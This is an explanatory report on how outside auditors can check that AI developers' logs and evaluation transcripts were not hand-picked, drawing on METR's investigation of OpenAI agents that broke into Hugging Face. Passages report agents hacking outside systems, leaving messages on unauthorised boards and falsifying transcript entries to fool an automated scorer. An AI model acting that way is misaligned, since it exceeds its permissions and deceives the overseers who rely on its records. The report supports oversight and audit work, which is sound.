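# How outside auditors can check that the AI logs and evaluations they see were not hand-picked

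## What a hand-picked sample hides and what an auditor must establish

In AI auditing, someone outside an AI developer examines its systems, records and claims. The developer is the company that builds or runs the AI system and holds its records. The auditor is any outside person or body that checks the developer's claims, even if the contract uses "evaluator", "assessor" or "investigator" instead. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) observed that outsiders are often ill-equipped to judge whether a developer's actions match its stated principles. It called for third-party auditing and for audit trails, which are records of how a developer built and used a system.

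An audit trail helps outside auditors only if they see the right part of it, and the developer often decides which part they see. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that the companies can almost dictate terms to their evaluators. Leading companies have since committed to wider access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of that access useful. The answer depends partly on how auditors get the particular records they read.

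### The records a developer holds

The basic unit is the transcript, the record of one AI run. It contains the inputs the system received, its outputs, the actions it took (such as opening a file, running a command or contacting a website) and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

Training and evaluations both generate transcripts. In much of training, the model attempts tasks and software scores the attempts. In an evaluation, researchers give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves. OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluations test into three groups: whether a model can plausibly show some capability, how well its safeguards hold against an attack, and how models compare under equivalent conditions.

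Logs also vary with how a model is used. A developer's staff use its models, including some that no customer can reach, and customers use the released ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, notes that internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product and that particular customers may receive versions with different guardrails. A thousand harmless customer chats are therefore weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it writes code inside the company's own network. Developers also hold other records, such as incident reports, decision logs and accounts of how they used their computing power, which are useful to an auditor mainly for checking the transcripts.

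### Why auditors read only samples

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outsiders found when they went to OpenAI's premises to form their own view of how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR, works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. OpenAI had planned only one visit, from 29 to 31 July. It invited the team back for 5 to 6 August, partly to clear up questions about how it had put the datasets together, and again for 15 to 16 August to supply a more comprehensive set of transcripts. METR took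 no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens (pieces of words) is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take about fifty hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them all. METR had AI agents do most of the reading and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of model access. These transcripts were already a selection, since the test had launched tens of thousands of agents.

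Auditors are also short of time. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four. A voluntary standard in the field says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that external evaluators commonly have limited access, information and time. Some of these limits exist for good reasons. Customer logs, for instance, contain other people's conversations, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats developers' privacy and security concerns as ones that any workable arrangement must accommodate.

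So auditors will keep reading samples. A fairly small sample can support a conclusion about a very large body of records, but whether it does depends on who chose it and how.

### Two hundred clean transcripts out of 10,000

Suppose a developer holds 10,000 transcripts and 100 of them show serious misconduct, such as an agent breaking into a system it had no permission to access for its task. An auditor asks for 200. The developer knows which 100 are bad, sets them aside, and hands over 200 of the remaining 9,900. All 200 are genuine, and the developer can truthfully say it edited nothing. The auditor's report that the 200 transcripts contained no misconduct would also be true.

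The auditor has nevertheless learned nothing about the other 9,800. The developer could have handed over these same 200 whether none of the 10,000 transcripts were bad or 9,800 were, so the sample gives no evidence of how many of the rest are bad. A random sample would tend to reflect that number. If 100 of the 10,000 were bad, a random 200 would contain two of them on average, and at least one about 87% of the time. If 9,800 were bad, around 196 of the 200 would be bad.

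A developer may be able to hand-pick a clean sample even if it has never read its own transcripts. It can't pick out the clean ones one by one, but it may well know which product, month or type of task gave trouble, and choosing by any of these would work nearly as well.

Three terms from statistics and auditing are useful here. The population is all the records the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, in this case the 10,000 transcripts. The frame is the list the sample is actually drawn from, which should match the population but may be shorter. A curated sample is one whose contents could have been influenced by someone with an interest in the result, as the 200 clean transcripts could have been.

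Even fairly demanding audits can leave this problem unresolved. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels, according to how much the auditor verifies and how much the auditor takes on trust. It proposes the second level, "moderate assurance", as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An audit at that level lasts for months, and the auditors receive samples of training and testing logs and rerun some of the company's own evaluations. According to the paper, they should catch cherry-picked evaluation results, but they assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Drawing the samples at random from a full list would justify the assumption that they are representative. If the developer chose the logs, the auditors cannot justify that assumption by reading them, however carefully.

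### How a sample becomes curated

The definition of a curated sample leaves out motive, because a developer can shape a sample without meaning to mislead anyone. The investigation at OpenAI offers several examples.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July 2026. It chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, that day, and the second because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. These dates are sensible for a study of one attack, but they leave out agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their further intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had described publicly. An investigator limited to such dates can describe what happened between them but should not draw conclusions about other periods.

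An audit can be limited to certain systems as well as to certain dates. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that covers a company's most visible or best-behaved system while the company runs something riskier elsewhere. The favourable finding is correct for the audited system but misleads readers who take it to describe the whole company.

Keyword searches can skew a sample in less obvious ways. For the team's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it said it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. This is a reasonable way to locate an attack quickly, but it misses any agent that took part without using the expected words. It also fills the sample with suspicious transcripts, which can make the developer look worse than a random sample would, and auditors can't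 use such a sample to estimate how common the behaviour was among all the agents.

Records may also change or disappear without any employee touching them. METR found that many of its transcripts were missing small pieces, often because the agent's software environment had reset and wiped the recent part of its record. Some agents had also learned to falsify entries, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a human investigator. Transcripts with these problems don't show an auditor what actually happened, and a deliberate deletion by the company could leave much the same gap as a reset.

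Repeated drawing is harder to excuse. A developer makes several random draws in private and shows the auditor only the most favourable one. The sample looks random because each draw was random, but the developer chose which draw to show. This could also happen innocently. An employee draws 200 transcripts, finds that a few of the files will not open, discards the whole draw and makes another without mentioning it. If the longest and most eventful runs tend to produce the files that will not open, the draw the auditor sees will be less eventful than the population.

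Finally, a developer may withhold some of what the auditor has selected. Privacy law, trade secrets and export controls can be lawful reasons to do so. The public can face the same problem on a smaller scale when an auditor publishes a report. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed thirty in the published version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers of that version at least know that something is missing, unlike the auditor with the 200 clean transcripts.

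### Four things to establish

An auditor who wants to reason from 200 transcripts to all 10,000 has to establish four things:

- The frame is complete: every record in the population is on the list.
- The records are unaltered: each one still reads as it did when the system created it.
- The draw was not steered: nobody with an interest in the result influenced which records came up.
- Every selected record is accounted for: the developer produced it, or the auditor counted it as missing.

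All four of these conditions must hold. In each of the following cases, the developer satisfies three and breaks one, and the auditor still sees none of the 100 bad transcripts in the population.

The sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws, may be incomplete. Suppose an internal coding agent produced 400 of the 10,000 transcripts, including all 100 bad ones. Its logs sit in a separate database that nobody thought to include, so the list has only 9,600 entries. The auditor draws 200 at random and receives all of them intact, but would find no bad transcripts even by reading all 9,600.

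*Altered records.* Suppose the list has all 10,000 entries and the random draw is fair. It selects 200 transcripts, two of which are bad. The developer learns which 200 the auditor wants and has a day to export the files. In that time, it removes the incriminating steps from the two bad transcripts, then delivers all 200. By waiting for the draw, the developer has to edit only two transcripts instead of finding and editing all 100 bad ones in advance.

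In a steered draw, the list is complete, the records are authentic and the developer delivers every record it says was drawn, but the developer ran the draw itself, in private. About 13 in every 100 random draws of 200 records will contain no bad transcript, so a developer that keeps drawing until it gets a clean sample will need seven or eight attempts on average. A computer can do this in well under a second. The auditor receives 200 random-looking record numbers and cannot tell from them that the developer discarded earlier draws.

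*Missing records.* The auditor draws 200 transcripts at random from a complete list of unaltered records, and the sample again includes two that show misconduct. The developer delivers 198 and says it cannot release the other two for legal reasons. The missing files are only 1% of the sample, but misconduct occurs in only 1% of the population, so two files are enough to hide all the misconduct the sample would have revealed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, in line with existing standards in financial auditing. Even when the justification is adequate, the auditor does not know what the two files contain, so the accurate finding is that 198 of the 200 selected transcripts showed no misconduct and the other two, either or both of which may show it, were not read.

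## Securing the right to see records before the audit begins

An auditor cannot establish any of these four conditions without the developer's help, because the developer controls the list of records, the files and the staff who know how the logging works. An auditor who has already started work has little to bargain with, so the two sides have to agree on terms before the audit begins. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how such terms work in practice, because METR published most of them, including several that restricted it.

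### Defining the population

METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July 2026, the day the first visit began. It limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part in the attack, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of the cybersecurity test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last of these. The others closely resemble questions in a post METR had published the day before. The agreement left out three questions from that post: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

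The choice of questions matters because each question covers a different set of records. To learn whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, an investigator would need transcripts from other months and other systems, which the agreement gave METR no right to see.

OpenAI's start and end dates narrowed the population further, and METR could check only the end date. Hugging Face had itself reported cutting the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts matched that report. METR's remit did not include confirming OpenAI's reason for starting on 26 June, so the investigation would not have found an agent that gained administrator access to Artifactory in early June.

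A developer that defines the population of records alone can leave out problem areas and still hand over every record the auditor is entitled to see. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing the definition before seeing any data. It might cover every run between two dates, on any of the company's systems, of any model that can execute commands, including runs that crashed or that staff stopped. If the developer wants a narrower definition, which it may have good reason to, the report can print both definitions and the developer's reason.

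### Searching the logs directly or asking staff

METR could not query OpenAI's infrastructure. It could ask for datasets, and OpenAI supplied additional ones on several occasions.

With direct access, an auditor can run a search, see how many records match, then change the wording and compare the counts. An auditor who depends on requests sees only what the developer sends back. The employee handling the request may misunderstand it, search only one of three databases, or trim the results to keep the file manageable, and in each case the auditor receives a dataset that looks plausible. The developer also learns from the request what the auditor is looking for before it hands anything over.

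Some requests for records fail for practical reasons. METR's transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the times itself and tested its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The method seems to have worked well enough, but METR had to take OpenAI's word that reconstructing all the times was infeasible.

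A developer that will not give outsiders a login can still let them control the search. The auditor writes the query, an employee runs it on the live system while the auditor watches, and the auditor keeps the exact query and the number of matches. METR did something similar when it examined one large body of files outside its main dataset together with an OpenAI researcher.

### Keeping records until the auditor arrives

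An auditor's right to see records does not help if the records have already been erased. On 6 July 2026, shortly before the attack, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory after a security problem. Agents had been using the old copy to leave messages for one another, and OpenAI attests that the switch erased all of those messages. METR saw no message-board activity from 26 June to 6 July, and only one transcript from before 6 July, which OpenAI supplied at METR's request. OpenAI attested that METR was missing no critical steps from this interval, but METR had little other evidence for more than half of the eighteen-day investigation period.

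The switch had an ordinary security purpose, but it shows why a retention clause needs to take effect before the audit begins, because the agreement of 29 July came three weeks after the messages had disappeared. A useful retention duty is a standing one that names each class of record, fixes how long the developer must keep it from the moment the system creates it, and suspends all routine deletion as soon as an incident comes to light.

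The duty should also cover the models. METR could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. There are sound safety reasons for restricting access to such a model, but an auditor who cannot run it cannot test whether the transcripts are typical of its behaviour.

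### Time, computing power and interviews

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. For comparison, METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which one or two people spent three weeks stress-testing the company's internal monitoring of its agents.

When an audit uses AI to read transcripts, computing power matters as much as the number of days allowed. OpenAI first limited METR's analysis to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and later to 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would take about two hours and forty minutes at the first limit and about sixteen minutes at the last. Investigators reread transcripts as new questions come up. Twenty readings would take about 54 hours at the first limit, longer than the first visit, and about five and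 a half hours at the last. An auditor short of computing power has to read less and will be tempted to choose whatever looks most interesting.

The access terms also have to cover safeguards on any AI model that auditors use to read the records. When METR used OpenAI's model to analyze a cyberattack, the filters that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks at first interfered with the analysis. OpenAI then gave METR a version without those filters, which METR calls crucial to its work.

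METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company had assembled the datasets. OpenAI explained its keyword searches during the second visit, after METR's first report raised questions about the data. Auditors should interview whoever wrote the search, since a manager may know what the search was for without knowing what it left out.

### Publishing findings, redactions and refusals

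OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work in general outline, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could remove almost anything else. Still, because METR could describe its terms, readers know that it did not choose the dates and could not search the logs. METR also stated at the start of its report that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the conclusions except those noted in the text.

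These terms were looser than some that METR had accepted a month earlier. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. A right of approval lets a company block an entire report, rather than only remove parts of it as a right of redaction does.

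An auditor also needs the right to publish a list of what it asked for and did not receive. Otherwise, a developer can refuse the most revealing request without consequence, because the published report will look the same as if the auditor had never asked.

### Dependence on the developer's goodwill

METR defends the arrangement largely by pointing to how OpenAI used its discretion. The company brought outsiders in while its own inquiry was still running, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice invited the team back after METR pointed out gaps. METR regards this as a strong precedent. It also acknowledges that the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

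The defence supports OpenAI's conduct in August better than it supports the July terms. OpenAI had no stated duty to extend the investigation after the first visit. If it had declined, METR would have had only the transcripts OpenAI had selected by keyword. A less willing developer could have refused the extension without breaching the same agreement.

NPR also describes a lopsided power dynamic between evaluators and the companies they assess, without uniform rules. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. Taking payment from a company makes an evaluator more dependent on it. METR takes no payment from OpenAI for such assessments, but Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, an outside auditor who works inside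 a developer with access close to an employee's. That evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, with which Anthropic already runs a joint business group.

Employees who talk to auditors may be at risk as well. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an auditor's right to interview staff is of little use if staff are afraid to talk.

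### Access and control over selection in the newer terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Several sets of terms followed that differ widely in how much auditors may see, but for sampling, it matters more who chooses the records.

More than 100 people signed the first, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and have the same access as highly privileged employees, and that companies not retaliate against them. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Many of the signatories work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from wider access,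 though others are academics with no obvious stake.

The letter has no rule on sampling or on how long developers must keep records. Its access condition could still let auditors choose which records they see. The signatories define equal access by comparison with senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments, and senior staff can often search the logs themselves. But if those employees work from extracts that another team prepares, an auditor with equal access gets the same extracts.

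Apollo Research tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. On 30 September, it published principles that it describes as a framework for assessments that test specific claims and report the results publicly. The day before, its researchers had argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In a separate essay, Apollo Research calls for outside review of the training process, including intermediate versions of a model and transcripts from training.

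Testing a specific claim helps with sampling because the claim determines which records to sample from. In November Apollo agreed to spend four months at OpenAI with a team of six, assessing four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This claim covers every internal run, so a single counterexample would refute it, while clean transcripts support it only if they are drawn from a full list of runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's description of the access for the first stage, which covers "selected" models and "relevant" training data. The description omits who selects the models and who judges relevance, so as written it provides access without control over selection.

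Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were in July. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that.

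In November 2025, OpenAI described outside assessment as an addition to its internal work and shared details of the confidentiality and publication terms it uses. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* followed in May 2026 with advice on designing evaluations. Both treat outsiders mainly as testers of models, and the right to test a model does not include the right to draw records from its logs. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement goes further. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, but this wording leaves room for OpenAI to choose which ones.

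METR's new assignment at OpenAI comes closest to giving an auditor control over which records it sees. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which the model's developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, or training on scored attempts at tasks. Within that run, METR is to set its own priorities and revise its own searches. Its access includes the records of OpenAI's monitors and the ability to sample transcripts from training and testing. METR had also published a proposal on 14 October for assessing such monitoring, and OpenAI says the two have preliminarily agreed on an assessment of that kind.

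METR's control covers only one run, however. Defining it as "the largest run" leaves little room for picking a flattering one. But most of the agents in the July attack came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and an auditor who sees only one run cannot tell whether something similar is happening in another.

Anthropic's terms for METR, announced in October, are broader. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch report, says the six have company laptops, office space and tools roughly similar to those used by Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports and can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the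 lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's permission to publish. METR can draw its own samples if the tools include a search of the full logs, but the reported terms do not mention sampling.

Some researchers think OpenAI's November terms fall well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors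 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

For sampling, the restriction on interviews probably matters more than the lack of access to Slack messages. The messages would help an auditor learn that a database exists, but an engineer could also mention it if they didn't need permission first.

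### Developers' objections

Developers may resist giving auditors access to records because of concerns about users' privacy, trade secrets, security and cost. These concerns apply to different parts of an audit. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of leading AI companies, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and as a complement to the companies' own teams.

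Privacy is the strongest objection to handing over customers' conversations. It applies much less to evaluations and internal test runs, which may contain no customer data. Even the evaluators' open letter accepts an exception for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. This exception leaves a gap in the records the auditor can sample, so the developer should at least tell the auditor how many records it has excluded and from which products.

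Trade secrets are mostly a reason to limit publication. Details of how a company trains its models could help competitors, but an auditor can read them under a confidentiality agreement and leave them out of the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats confidentiality as a reason to give auditors deep, secure access. It argues that public disclosure is not enough because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

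The security objection to giving auditors access has some merit. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in one and probed METR's public-facing systems in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is still an attractive target. Working on the developer's premises and machines, as METR did at OpenAI and now does at Anthropic, keeps the records where they already are. It also leaves the developer in control of the equipment, which an auditor who suspects tampering has to take into account.

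Long audits take up developers' staff time, can interfere with release schedules, and strain auditors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is right if they try to read everything, or if they read whatever they happen to receive. Drawing a few hundred transcripts at random from a full list takes far less work for both the auditor and the company, though someone has to compile the list.

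### What the law requires

At the federal level, the United States relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that the steps are voluntary and that the document is a sign that there will be no government regulation for now. If a signatory refuses to provide records, the auditor cannot enforce the pledge. Government bodies have stronger tools. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI companies, and the state of California has sued OpenAI. Both may obtain records that no auditor has seen, but they would obtain them for their own cases.

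Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a standing power to require providers of general-purpose AI models to hand over the documentation the Act prescribes and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations and may request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

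These powers come closer than most of the voluntary agreements to letting the outside party choose which records it sees, because the Commission writes its own requests. It could ask for a list of all evaluation runs, and then for files it selected from that list, if it needed them to assess compliance. But neither article sets a rule on sampling or a minimum period for keeping transcripts. The Act requires providers to keep certain logs for at least six months, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, and this requirement had not taken effect by the end of 2026.

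The powers also belong only to the Commission, so a nonprofit such as METR benefits from them only if the Commission appoints it. The fine for incomplete information gives a developer a reason not to leave records off its list, but it deters only to the extent that someone can tell records are missing.

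## Checking that no records are missing

A list that leaves out only some of the bad records can still mislead an auditor who samples from it at random. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 transcripts in the running example come from a service that runs long research tasks overnight, and 80 of the 100 bad transcripts are among them. If the developer leaves that service off its list, the auditor draws 200 transcripts from the other 8,000, only 20 of which are bad. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad transcript falls from about 87% to about 40%.

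A bigger sample only partly helps. A random sample of 1,000 from the same 8,000 transcripts would contain a bad one about 93% of the time, but the auditor would estimate that about 0.25% of transcripts are bad, which is the rate on the list, when the rate across the company is 1%.

The frame's coverage is the share of the population it includes, here 80%. An auditor who knows the coverage can work out the worst case. If every record on a list with 80% coverage is clean, anywhere from zero to 20% of the records in the population could still be bad, because the auditor has no information about the rest. With 98% coverage the upper limit is 2%, still double the true rate in the example. An auditor looking for rare misconduct therefore needs nearly complete coverage, or a good reason to believe that the missing records resemble the others. That belief is often doubtful, because a system that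 nobody thought to list is likely to be new, experimental or poorly documented, and staff may supervise it less closely.

In 2026, Anthropic missed relevant records when it searched its own evaluations. In July it announced that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Anthropic later explained that it had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts so that it could disclose quickly, and that the agents had missed a set in which models also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. Anthropic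 then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. SecurityWeek reports that the company found no further cases of comparable or greater severity.

The July count of three was correct only for the transcripts Anthropic had searched, not for the whole company. METR's need for the records served as a check for missing ones, although apparently nobody had planned this.

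### What accounting rules require

Financial auditors have long faced the same problem, since the company under audit supplies most of the documents. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Under *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, auditors who rely on information produced by the company should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. Asking staff is not enough by itself. The standard also treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

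The standard separates the claim that recorded transactions really happened, which accountants call existence or occurrence, from the claim that every transaction that belongs in the books is there, which they call completeness. The two claims need separate tests. An auditor can check every sale in the ledger against a signed contract without learning anything about a loan that the company never entered. An AI developer that wants to look safe, like a company that wants to hide its debts, has a reason to leave records out, so the auditor mostly needs to worry about missing records.

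Two other rules from financial auditing are also useful for AI audits. If an auditor picks items because they look suspicious or important, the results "cannot be projected to the entire population", in the PCAOB's words. The same applies to transcripts that a developer has found by keyword. The second rule applies when a company gives auditors an electronic document that it received from an outside source, such as a supplier's bill. Auditors must learn how the company received and handled the document, and must test either whether the company changed it or the controls over its handling. A release by the PCAOB (2025) confirmed that this rule applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An AI auditor who receives a cloud provider's bill as a spreadsheet from the developer has the same reason for caution, and could ask the provider for the bill directly.

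### An inventory of every system that writes records

The auditor first makes an inventory of every place a model can run, including customer products, internal tools, training runs, evaluations and any machines that contractors use. This works better than starting with the logs that staff happen to remember. For each place, the auditor asks where the records go, how many were written in the period, how long the company keeps them and who can delete them. The auditor can then check the answers against a source that doesn't rely on memory, such as the list of accounts with permission to load the company's models. If an account can run a model but writes to no log in the inventory, either a log is missing or the company is not recording those runs, and the auditor should report it in either case.

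Election auditors depend on a similar document called a ballot manifest, which lists every container of ballots and the number of ballots in each. To check a machine count, they use the manifest to draw paper ballots at random from storage, then examine them by hand. If box A holds 250 ballots and box B holds 300, a random draw of the number 412 refers to the 162nd ballot in box B. This lets auditors draw any ballot on the manifest even though the ballots are not individually numbered.

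The manifest also gives a total that auditors can compare with the number of people who signed in to vote. For this comparison to be much use, officials have to compile the manifest without copying figures from the voting machines. Otherwise, if a machine lost 500 ballots, the manifest would omit the same 500. If the manifest lists a ballot that nobody can find, the auditors will notice when that ballot is selected, and a cautious procedure treats it as a vote against the reported winner. Ballots that are in a box but not in the manifest can never be selected, so officials find them only by recounting boxes or comparing totals.

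A manifest of AI records could list each database, the number of transcripts it holds for each day, and the first and last record number. The auditor could then choose a few days at random and recount their transcripts on the live system. Recounting would catch a database whose contents the manifest understated, but the auditor needs a figure from another source to catch a database that the manifest left out entirely.

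### Comparing the list with independent counts

The most useful figures are the ones a company keeps for another purpose, particularly where money depends on them. Cloud providers bill for computing time, and developers bill customers for the text their models process, so someone would probably complain if these figures were badly wrong.

Suppose the provider's bill shows 50,000 hours of computing for agent runs in the period, and each transcript records how many hours its run took. The 8,000 transcripts on the developer's list add up to 40,000 hours, an average of five hours each, which leaves 10,000 hours unexplained. If the missing runs were of average length, there would be about 2,000 of them, the actual number in the running example. If they lasted 50 hours each, there would be only 200. The auditor can tell that something is missing and roughly how much computing it used, but can only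 guess the number of runs until the developer accounts for the gap.

Accountants call this kind of comparison an analytical procedure. It is much better at detecting a missing system than a few missing files. If the developer removed only the 100 bad transcripts, the gap would be 500 hours, or 1% of the bill. Crashed jobs and idle machines could easily explain a gap that small.

Serial numbers can reveal smaller omissions. If a central service gives each run the next number as it starts, a list of 8,000 transcripts numbered between 1 and 10,000 has 2,000 gaps, and removing even one transcript leaves a gap. The auditor can also estimate the total number of runs from the sample alone. The standard estimate is *m* + *m*/*n* − 1, where *m* is the highest serial number in the sample and *n* is the sample size. If the highest number among the 200 sampled transcripts is 9,950, the estimate is 9,950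 + 49.75 − 1, or about 9,999. A developer that claimed to have only 8,000 runs would need to explain the difference.

Many logging systems label records with long random codes, which have no order, so auditors cannot find missing records by looking for gaps in the numbering. Separate systems may also keep separate counters, so omitting all of one system's records would leave no gap in the others. Auditors who expect to return could ask the developer to number all runs from one counter and to assign each number before the run begins.

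### Tracing items from a second source

A completeness test takes items from a source other than the developer's records and looks for each one in those records. For example, an auditor can start from the actions an AI took and look for the transcript of each, because starting from the transcripts would never reveal an action whose transcript is missing. Financial auditors do the same when they take shipping documents from the warehouse and look for each shipment in the sales ledger.

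AI agents leave many traces outside their transcripts. They change code, send messages, open support tickets and connect to other computers, and each of these actions may appear in a log that a different team or company maintains. The auditor draws entries from these logs at random and asks for the transcript behind each one.

A small test is enough to reveal a large omission. If one item in five came from an unlisted system, the chance that 30 random items would all lead to a transcript on the list is 0.8 to the 30th power, or about one in 800. The same test is likely to miss a small omission. If only 1% of items had no transcript, all 30 would lead to one about 74% of the time.

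The result also depends on what the auditor counts as an item. If the items are messages, the test measures the share of messages sent by listed agents, not the share of agents that are listed. Each message is another chance for its sender to come up, so the test is more likely to reveal a missing agent that sent many messages than one that sent few.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

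With two separate lists of the same kind of record, an auditor can estimate how many records appear on neither. Biologists use the method to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose a developer's evaluation team has a list of 800 runs, its security team has a list of 500, and 400 runs are on both. Of the security team's 500 runs, 400, or 80%, are on the evaluation team's list. If that list also contains 80% of all runs, the total is 800 ÷ 0.8, or 1,000. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap:

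800 × 500 ÷ 400 = 1,000

The lists contain 900 different runs between them (800 + 500 − 400), so about 100 runs are on neither. With lists this long, chance alone would move the estimate by only about 30 in either direction.

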